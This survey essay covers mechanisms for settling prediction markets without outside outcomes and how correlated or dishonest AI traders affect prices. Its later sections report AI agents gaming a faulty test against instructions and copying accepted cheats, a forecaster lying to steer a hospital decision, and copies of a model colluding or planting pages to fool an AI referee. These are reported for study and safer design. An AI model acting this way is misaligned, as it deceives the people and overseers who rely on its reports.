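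## What settles the bet when no outside event does?

Some questions, such as whether the idea behind a proof is sound or whether a plan is safe, never get an official answer. Others get one too late for a reward to matter. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, imagines a manager who asks a forecaster for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If her fee is due at the end of the quarter, she should answer zero, because she will be paid only if the firm survives. Experts who forecast global catastrophes have the same problem.

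A market on a question that no outside event will settle needs a substitute for the event, and traders who want to make money will predict the substitute. In market making, the substitute is the judge's final opinion. Other designs use the last trader's forecast, a collection of evidence, an AI model, or a judge who hears only the disputes worth her time.

If finding the answer is possible but expensive, occasional checks are enough. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only some chance that the operator will score a report. For example, if researchers may repeat one of ten studies and forecasters don't know which, honest forecasts for all ten give them the best expected score.

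### Betting on what a judge would conclude

Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014, reposted in 2020) describes a scheme that uses disagreement to decide what to check. In its example, two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Both want to convince Judy, who has much less time and knowledge than they do.

1. Judy asks both experts to bet on what she will believe if she hears the whole argument.
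2. If one of them won't bet, she can declare the matter settled and save her time.
3. If both will bet, she finds out what odds each will accept. Suppose each is two thirds sure of winning, and so is willing to risk $200 to gain $100. Judy takes the other side of both bets. The loser pays her $200 and she pays the winner $100, so she makes $100 whichever way she rules.
4. She keeps raising the stakes until one of two things happens. The experts may retreat to nearly the same odds, which then tell her how likely she would be to accept the claim. Or her guaranteed profit may become large enough to pay for her time, in which case she hears the argument and rules.

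The stakes have to rise because small bets reveal little about what the bettor believes. Alice might risk ten cents to win one cent on a claim she doubts, just for the chance to persuade Judy.

Judy may be unable to follow the whole argument even if she has time, so the experts can also bet on smaller claims, such as a summary of what one study shows. If Bob thinks Alice's summary is misleading, he offers his own, and they bet on which Judy would find more helpful. She has to read each claim as she would have at the start, so an expert who calls an algorithm "efficient" can't win later by explaining that the word has a technical meaning.

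Christiano's example is the number of trees in North America. If Bob lies about the total, Alice can dispute his figure for Canada, the US or Mexico, then his figure for one part of that country, and so on down to a single hill, where Judy can easily settle the dispute. Bob should be unwilling to bet much on a lie that would lose there. Most disputes should therefore end with the experts agreeing on the odds, so Judy would rarely have to judge one herself.

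For long arguments, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. The experts start with as many points as she is willing to spend, and an expert who runs out can't make more claims. To keep luck from deciding the argument, the stake on each of N similar claims should be at most about 1/√N of the total. With 100 claims, the limit is a tenth of the total, because the wins and losses on 100 even bets typically differ by about ten stakes.

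The experts also have a reason to settle their differences in private. If each expects to win with 60% probability, both bet at poor odds and Judy keeps the difference. They would do better to look up the missing fact or consult another expert first.

A reader, cousin_it, objected that the odds will depend on which expert is richer or more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one expert will risk as much as Judy's time is worth, and that otherwise she can give the experts budgets of minutes. cousin_it also worried that two experts, especially AI systems, could cooperate to mislead her when a question has more than two possible answers. Christiano agreed that the scheme needs at least one expert to argue for the truth, and said he was counting on some of them wanting to. That assumes part of what an oversight scheme is supposed to achieve. Letting more experts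 in would help, since a newcomer could profit by betting against the other two if Judy would recognise the better argument.

### Paying people for agreeing with one another

Peer prediction needs no judge. It rewards people based on how their answers relate to other people's. In the simplest version, two people earn a reward if their answers match, which can discourage them from being specific. Lehmann gives the example of a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species should still answer "lynx", because the other person probably can't be more specific. More sophisticated formulas make honesty an equilibrium, but participants may still be able to collude. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and doesn't yet recommend using them, because there is little evidence that they work and most participants can't understand them. In one of the better results, Ezra Karger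 and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 1,284 people. Those paid for predicting the forecasts of a proven team were more accurate than those with no such incentive.

### Letting the last trader settle the bet

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn peer prediction into a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give one of their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small probability α, and the last forecast takes the place of the event. If the last trader gives the claim a probability of r, a trader who moved the forecast from p to q receives

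r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is Hanson's rule with a Yes share that pays r dollars, much as shares in Hubinger's design pay the judge's probability. The last k traders get a flat fee instead. If the operator wants to score 44 traders on average and k is 6, it sets α to 1/(44 + 6), or 2%. Nobody knows when the market will end, so each trader has an 89% chance of being paid by the formula.

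Suppose a trader thinks the claim is 70% likely after seeing the earlier forecasts and her own evidence. If she reports this honestly, the last trader will know everything she knows and more. She can't tell which way the extra evidence will point, so she expects the last forecast to be 70% on average. The formula pays best for reporting that average, which is also her real belief.

But a trader's forecast influences the last forecast, so she might gain by lying. In an example from the paper, the market starts at 50%. The first trader's evidence implies a 49% chance that the claim is true, though different evidence could have implied 99%. The second trader, whose forecast settles the market, knows almost nothing. If the first trader honestly reports 49%, she earns almost nothing. If she reports 99%, the second trader believes her and reports about 99% too, so the first trader earns about 0.64.

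The flat fee for the last k traders prevents this, because at least k others then forecast after anyone the operator scores. Their own evidence will probably contradict a lie and move the last forecast back towards the truth. By the paper's formula, six later traders are enough if everyone has a yes-or-no clue that is right 80% of the time. More are needed if the clues are finely graded, because a trader can then tell a smaller lie, which is harder to correct.

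The proof assumes that:

- traders are rational, indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs;
- different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what earlier ones saw;
- everyone's evidence has at least some minimum strength;
- the traders' clues are independent of one another once the true answer is given.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, although ordinary markets also need something like it if traders are to immediately disclose what they know. If all the traders have read the same mistaken article, the last to trade will repeat the mistake, probably with more confidence than the first. Traders only have to predict what a better-informed trader will think of the proof or the plan, without checking it themselves, and this helps only if the traders' evidence is good.

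Uninformative equilibria also remain. If everyone else will say 50% whatever happens, a trader who honestly says 80% loses 0.22, so she says 50% too. Srinivasan and colleagues can't rule out this equilibrium, but they show that it pays nothing to any trader the formula applies to, except possibly the first, whereas honest forecasting pays. In another equilibrium, all the traders swap the meanings of yes and no.

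Colluding traders could earn more than honest ones. A group that agreed in advance to say 99% would collect about 0.64 in total whether or not the claim was true, while a group whose honest forecasts ended at 80% would collect about 0.19. A variant that scores each trader against the forecast a fixed number of steps later is even easier to abuse. If that number is even, traders who alternate between 0% and 100% all earn infinite rewards. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer scoring against a single final forecast, partly because it limits what the operator can lose. They leave tests of the design to future work and consider them the most important next step.

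### Letting the evidence settle the bet

Hossain and colleagues want evidence that people can inspect to settle the bet, instead of another trader's belief. Their main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at some task. Traders can submit test questions as well as bets, and each question counts in favour of every model that answers it correctly. The market closes when it has K questions. If a fraction θᵢ of them support model i, a lottery chooses the winner, and model i wins with probability

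exp(θᵢ/τ)/Σ exp(θⱼ/τ).

The operator chooses τ, which sets how random the lottery is. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50. A then wins with probability 88% if τ is 0.1, but only 55% if τ is 1.

The lottery limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. Someone who has bet on B would like to withhold questions that A gets right. If she holds M of the K questions, withholding some of them changes the models' chances of winning by a total of at most M/(Kτ). With two models and five of 100 questions, she can change each model's chances by at most 25 percentage points if τ is 0.1, and by at most 2.5 points if τ is 1. The operator can make her gain as small as it likes, but only by raising τ, which makes the lottery more random. If one trader holds a large share of the evidence, τ has to be high for everyone.

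Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator can count which model did best, because the lottery only has to give traders a reason to submit their evidence. But then the answer has to come from that count rather than from the market price. If τ is 1, a trader who is certain that A has 70 correct answers and the other model has 50 should still value a share in A at 55 cents.

Traders also earn money for contributing evidence. The market uses Hanson's formula, but b falls as good evidence accumulates. If both models are priced at 50 cents and a trader's questions reduce b from 100 to 95, she earns $3.47 whichever model wins, provided she leaves the prices unchanged. She would earn less on average if the market were already nearly sure of the answer.

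The theorem covers traders who withhold evidence, but not those who invent it. Peer prediction can't check the evidence, because the people checking it may have bets of their own. Hossain and colleagues therefore propose using a language model to reject irrelevant, wrong or duplicate submissions. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can bid for the right to challenge it by putting up a stake and writing a counter-argument. The model then rules again. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

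A challenger is therefore betting on what the model will decide on a second reading, much as Christiano's experts bet on Judy. If the model has a persistent blind spot, challenging it is unprofitable even for someone who is right. Hossain and colleagues admit that the model is a single point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer mistakes. Their paper is purely theoretical and assumes that evidence is free to collect, though good test questions rarely are.

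### Ruling on ordinary markets

Even when a market is about a public event, somebody has to decide whether the event counts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The rules counted him as out of power if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether a version of Claude would be the top-ranked AI model on April 30, 2026. The rules didn't name a ranking, so the researchers left the market out of their study. In February 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Polymarket* page, Kalshi called Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on the disputed bet.

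Kalshi's own staff make these decisions. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone posts an answer along with a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody challenges it. If the dispute continues, people who own UMA's digital tokens vote on it, and those who vote for the losing answer pay a penalty. To avoid the penalty, a voter has to predict how the others will vote, as in the lynx game.

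Voters may also have bet on the result. A Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, summarised by The Defiant (2026), found that the ten largest holders cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. At least 60% of active voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money at stake. The Defiant's report covers an $85 million dispute over a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, and *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the total trading volume of disputed Polymarket events at about $972 million.

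An AI model that holds no shares could be a more neutral referee. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models in this role on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already resolved. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. All three read the same web sources, up to ten per question, and answered yes or no. Always answering no would have been right 59% of the time.

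| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by each model's stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

Voting helped only slightly, because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. Nearly all of the drop in the last row must have occurred before the discussion began, because of some other difference between the two set-ups. After reading one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, and 43 of those changes were improvements. These figures don't support Kota's explanation that confident but mistaken models persuaded the others.

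More usefully, the models' agreement and confidence helped predict when they were right. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% on sports to 58% on companies.

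Many mistakes came from missing evidence. For one question about whether the S&P 500 had risen above a certain level, the search returned only forecasts from earlier years. All three models answered no because they treated the lack of later reports as evidence that it had not.

In a market with this kind of referee, traders predict what the models will conclude from the pages the models find in their search. A trader might profit by getting a misleading page into the results. Kota could measure the models' accuracy only because Kalshi had already ruled on every question. No such record exists for whether a proof idea is sound, so an AI referee would be another judge whose accuracy is hard to measure.

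### Forecasters who can steer a decision

UMA's voters can influence a result they have bet on. A forecaster can also influence the result through the forecast alone, if people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. To get the best score for accuracy, a model should predict exactly 70%. The hospital then withholds the care, so the risk stays at 90%, and 70% is the closest prediction to 90% that doesn't trigger the care.

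The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, and choose the option with the lower risk. Under the logarithmic score, the model still does better by lying. If it honestly reports a 20% risk with the care and 90% without, the patient gets the care, and the model's expected score is −0.50. If it says that the care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care, so the false forecast is never tested. The model's honest forecast of 90% then has an expected score of −0.33, because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% one. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem affects every single-forecaster scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

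Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The hospital believes the most favourable forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. If both forecasters tell the lie about the care, both earn zero. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the honest forecaster can expect to gain 1.91 while the other loses the same amount. A forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because that raises both scores equally.

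Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and all the forecasters are honest about it. Among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this zero-sum kind can guarantee that result. Forecasts about the options not taken can still be wrong, though a large enough error would let a rival profit.

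Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on accuracy alone learned to steer the user towards predictable results. They became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but much less accurate about the others, and the user's results stopped improving. Networks trained on the zero-sum score didn't learn to steer the user, even when the two competing forecasts differed slightly. Training on the zero-sum score also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

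Joint scoring removes the reward for steering a decision, but a model with some other reason to steer it could accept a lower score. Joint scoring also needs a real outcome to score the forecasts for the chosen option. In market making, the judge's opinion takes the place of that outcome. If two predictors competed there, neither would gain by making the judge's opinion easier for both to predict, but one that could pull the judge towards its own forecast would still beat the other.

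## Do AI traders err independently, and what do dishonest ones do to the price?

Averaging forecasts helps only if the forecasters disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) showed that the squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, a result that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) restates. Suppose two traders put a claim at 90% and 60%, and it turns out to be true. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625, which is lower by 0.0225, the variance of the two forecasts. If both traders had said 75%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

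People on Kalshi disagree because they have seen different things and think in different ways. AI traders may be copies of one model, or different models that learned from much of the same text. If they all make the same mistake, a price set by many of them is little more informative than one forecaster's estimate.

### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

Error correlation measures how far two forecasters are wrong on the same questions. It is 1 if they are always wrong together and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose N forecasters are equally good, each has errors with variance σ², and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

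σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

For independent forecasters, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N. The crowd is therefore as reliable as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. This is the effective number of forecasters.

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.70 count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A thousand count as only 1.43, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If the correlation were 0.10, ten forecasters would count as 5.3 and a thousand as 9.9. This calculation covers only the part of the error that varies. If everyone is ten points too optimistic, the average will be too, however many forecasters there are.

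### Ten copies of one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how independently AI traders err in markets where every trader was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Each market offered a right and a wrong answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Ten copies traded in random order for three rounds through Hanson's market maker, with the liquidity parameter b set to 100. Each copy started with $100 and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions, so accurate copies could place larger bets later.

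On its turn, a copy saw the prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the answer's price, it spent a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference, up to 95%, on that answer. For example, a copy that is 95% confident in an answer priced at 50 cents spends $45 of its $100, which raises the price to 68 cents. If the next copy is 95% confident in the other answer, now priced at 32 cents, it spends $63 and raises that answer's price to 64 cents. The final price can depend heavily on who trades last. Begin and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and say it isn't the best strategy for this kind of market.

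The error correlation between honest copies was 0.70, so the ten counted as about 1.4 forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. The market's margin of error was 5.2 points, so trading brought no measurable benefit, but it may not have done any harm either. (The paper also gives 67.6% for a market with one dishonest copy, and other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%.)

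More copies didn't help. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies scored 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. A larger group shows more reliably which answer the model usually gives, but that answer can still be wrong.

### Why the copies agree

Most models are trained further after learning from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one a person or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after preference training. The last column applies the formula to ten copies.

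| Tulu 3 version | Error correlation | Accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 0.56 | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 0.80 | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 0.47 | 67.9% | 1.9 |
| 70 billion parameters, after | 0.75 | 78.1% | 1.3 |

In a second pair of models, from Princeton, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64. This is weaker evidence because the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, and a model that is nearly guessing makes nearly unrelated mistakes.

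The Tulu results are good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model agree more, though to some extent this only means that the model has become more consistent. Begin and colleagues got a similar effect by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%. The larger Tulu model also became ten points more accurate as its copies became more alike, so a smaller effective number doesn't have to mean a worse price. Comparing copies of one model can't show whether preference training makes different models more alike, which would matter more in a market that anyone may enter.

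Different models made more varied mistakes than copies of the same model. Across four small models from different developers, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a market that mixes models, so it is unclear how much the variety would improve the price.

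Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a change well within the margin of error. Random mistakes also lower the correlation, but without adding any information. Running the copies at different temperatures reduced the correlation about as much as the roles did, but accuracy fell to 66.0%.

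### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these tests are small, and the main one dates from 2024. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 350 models of many sizes. In one part of the survey, which covered 71 models and 14,042 four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though no public information links the two.

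This measure shows how often two models give the same wrong answer. It differs from error correlation because it doesn't show how often they fail on the same questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved forecasting questions. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which exaggerates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1, and even excellent forecasters share an error when an event surprises everyone.

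More recent models still share many mistakes on questions with known answers, though fewer than this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation between models from the same developer was 0.53 on a mixture of standard tests and 0.40 on a harder one. Between models from different developers, it was 0.46 and 0.38. Ten traders from different developers would therefore count as about two independent ones.

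Chen also points out that correlations between pairs don't determine how accurate a whole group will be. For example, three models might each be right half the time, with questions falling into four equally common kinds. In one group, all three models fail on the first kind, and a different model fails on each of the other kinds. In another group, all three succeed on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. The correlation between any two models is zero in both groups, so the formula counts each group as three independent forecasters. But a majority vote would be right 75% of the time in the first group and 25% of the time in the second.

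A market fails most seriously on questions that every trader gets wrong. Chen found that none of 67 models solved 17 (5.2%) of 330 mathematics problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models had implied that about 2% would go unsolved. A market that only chooses among its traders' own answers will fail on all 17.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best one combined two forecasts from an open model the researchers had trained to forecast with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 alone ranked only third in accuracy, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers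 chose the team on the same questions they used to score it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A market of Kelly traders would probably undervalue a forecaster like Grok 4, because the market weights traders by their own accuracy and not by what they add to the group.

Including weaker models may make errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The most independent group of judges didn't always give the most accurate majority vote, presumably because a weak judge's mistakes can outweigh the benefit of its independence.

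Averaging several forecasts from one model still improves accuracy somewhat. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Copies of a model should add more when they have read different things. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that giving each agent a different part of the information avoids herding. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

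### How a manipulator can improve the price

Variety also matters when some traders are dishonest, because a false price is corrected only if someone who disagrees trades against it. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that this correction works so well that manipulators make prices more accurate on average. His explanation is that manipulators trade for reasons unrelated to the truth, so they expect to lose money. Other traders can win that money by knowing more, which gives them an incentive to do research and place larger bets.

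Suppose the price in Hanson's market with b = 100 is 65 cents, and a day's research would show that the right probability is 70%. A trader who did the research and corrected the price would expect to earn only 56 cents, so nobody does it. If a manipulator pushes the price down to 30 cents, the expected profit from the same research rises to about $34.

Hanson's claim concerns the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything other traders might know, so it is consistent with a manipulator's trade moving the price when nobody responds to it. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, prove a version of the claim for a manipulator whose target price other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on prices because other traders allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate because it raises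 informed traders' profits.

Overcoming Bias lists the strong assumptions behind the proof: traders don't mind risk and have no budget limits, there is only one manipulator, and everyone knows how strongly that manipulator wants to move the price. A market of AI agents with small budgets, several of them dishonest, would break most of these assumptions. The proof also needs informed traders who can see that the price is wrong. If the honest traders all believe the same falsehood, none of them will bet against a manipulator who promotes it.

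### Manipulation experiments with people

Early experiments mostly supported Hanson. In the 1990s, the economist Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets at racetracks, and the odds recovered within about 20 minutes. In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, some traders in a laboratory market earned a bonus if observers watching the price came to believe a particular answer. These traders tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

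Those manipulators also had to bear their trading losses. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed this restraint. Eight ordinary traders each received a clue that was right two times out of three. Most rounds also included one manipulator, who knew the true answer and had a third of all the money. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much observers bet on the wrong outcome.

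Deck and colleagues compared the average price in each round with the ideal price, which would reflect all eight clues. Without manipulators, the correlation was 0.69 in one session and 0.59 in another. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. They ran only one session per condition, so differences between the groups of traders may account for some of the drop, but the market had clearly stopped combining the clues. Open offers to buy and sell remained informative, because the manipulators mainly influenced completed trades.

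A small price manipulation can last for weeks in a market with little trading. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly divided 817 markets on the exchange Manifold into three groups. They raised the price by five points in one group, lowered it by five in another and left the third alone. Moving a price cost them at most about $2. The ten-point gap between the raised and lowered prices was still about 7.3 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders, and where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question.

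Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the pushes lasted partly because they were small enough to keep the price plausible. Some traders may have treated the new price as information. These markets averaged 27 traders, who used a currency they could convert into charitable donations, but a later experiment with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when nobody attempts it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and made worse decisions. Similarly, Chen, Gao and colleagues show that when other traders can't be sure whether a trader has a large enough interest outside the market, its trades no longer reliably reveal what it knows.

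An AI model with some aim outside the market would resemble Deck and colleagues' manipulators more than the earlier ones, since losing a play-money balance wouldn't matter to it. How much it could distort the price would depend mostly on its share of the money and on whether it could get a new budget after losing the first.

### When most of the AI traders are dishonest

Begin and colleagues tested this by telling some of their ten copies to work out the truth and then bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which ten copies gave answers and reasons, read one another's, and then answered again. The dishonest debaters had to argue for the answer they thought was wrong.

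| Honest copies | Dishonest copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half the copies were honest, and worse when most were dishonest. The margins of error overlap in some rows, but not in the last. Budgets may explain part of the market's advantage. A copy that keeps betting against the truth has less money for the next question, whereas a dishonest debater keeps the same influence. Giving every copy a fresh $100 for each question would test this, but Begin and colleagues didn't do so.

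The dishonest copies also didn't reliably bet against the model's usual answer, probably because the small model lost track of which side it was supposed to take on many questions. If they had, nine of them should have brought the market's accuracy well below 50%. Their errors should also have had a correlation of about −0.70 with those of honest copies, since the correlation between honest copies was about 0.70. The measured correlation was −0.33. A more capable adversary could do much more damage, so the market's 59.6% accuracy in the last row is weak evidence that markets withstand dishonest majorities.

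### Do adversaries deter themselves?

Under Begin and colleagues' own settings, a trader can afford to overturn a confident price, although they also say that adversaries in their market "self-deter" because doing so takes a prohibitive amount of money. In Hanson's market, pushing an answer's price down from p to r costs b × ln(p/r). With b = 100, it costs $59 to lower a price from 90 cents to 50, and $68 to lower it from 99 cents to 50. Every copy started with $100. Under the trading rule, a dishonest copy that claimed 95% confidence in a false answer priced at 10 cents would spend $85, and the price of the true answer would fall from 90 cents to 38. If the copy lost, it would have little left for the next question, but the market would favor the false answer until somebody traded the price back.

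The experimenters' software cancelled a dishonest copy's bet whenever the price of the true answer was above a set threshold. The model received the same instructions as before and did not choose when to skip a bet.

With the threshold at 65 cents, the software cancelled nearly half of the dishonest bets. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight dishonest copies, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Even with nine dishonest copies and only one honest one, accuracy was at least as high as that of an honest copy answering alone.

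This strange result makes sense because the software used the answer key. It protected the price whenever the market strongly favoured the right answer, but not when it favoured a wrong one. A real adversary that wanted to mislead people would instead spend its money where the price was right. Begin and colleagues call the effect an upper bound because their agents were overconfident, but the software's access to the right answers is a more basic problem. A fair test would tell the dishonest agents to mislead whoever reads the price, show them their budgets, and let them decide when to trade.

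### Copies that might not compete

Hanson's argument also assumes that traders compete. A conspiracy among human traders is fragile because each member can profit by betting against the price the others are holding up.

Copies of one model may have less reason than human conspirators to betray each other. If they share an aim outside the market, money that one copy loses to another costs them nothing as a group. A human who considers betraying the group hopes that the rest will stay loyal, but a copy should expect the others to reason as it does and reach the same conclusion, so it can't count on being the only one to profit.

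How much traders can gain from colluding depends on what settles the bet. If an outside event settles it, traders in Hanson's market earn the most as a group by getting the closing price right. If another trader or a judge settles it, the group may earn more by agreeing on something false, as can happen in a self-resolving market.

Pricing software can learn to collude without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also arrived at high prices without being told to collude. Sellers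 gain directly from one another's high prices, so these results apply more to markets whose outcomes the traders decide themselves than to markets on outside events.

### Copying a cheat that worked

AI agents can also spread bad behaviour without coordinating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code, so only code written to fool that test could pass it. Vaid told the agents not to do this and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

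Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's earlier submissions, each labeled with whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats, which still showed how to pass the test, cheated anyway.

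The response depended strongly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading similarly among OpenAI agents that had found a shared message board. It says the strength of the effect is unclear, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

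A market's trading record could spread cheating, as Vaid's team records did. Suppose a trader plants a misleading web page that fools an AI referee, and the market pays out. Other agents can then see the trick and the profit. If they copy it, one bad ruling could lead to many more, and the richest traders would be those best at fooling the referee.

The timing of corrections mattered in Vaid's experiments. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. This is a reason to let traders challenge a ruling before the market pays, as Polymarket does, instead of correcting it afterwards. Vaid's agents were teammates who earned nothing by exposing a cheat, so we don't know from these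 experiments whether traders who could profit from exposing cheats would stop cheating from spreading.
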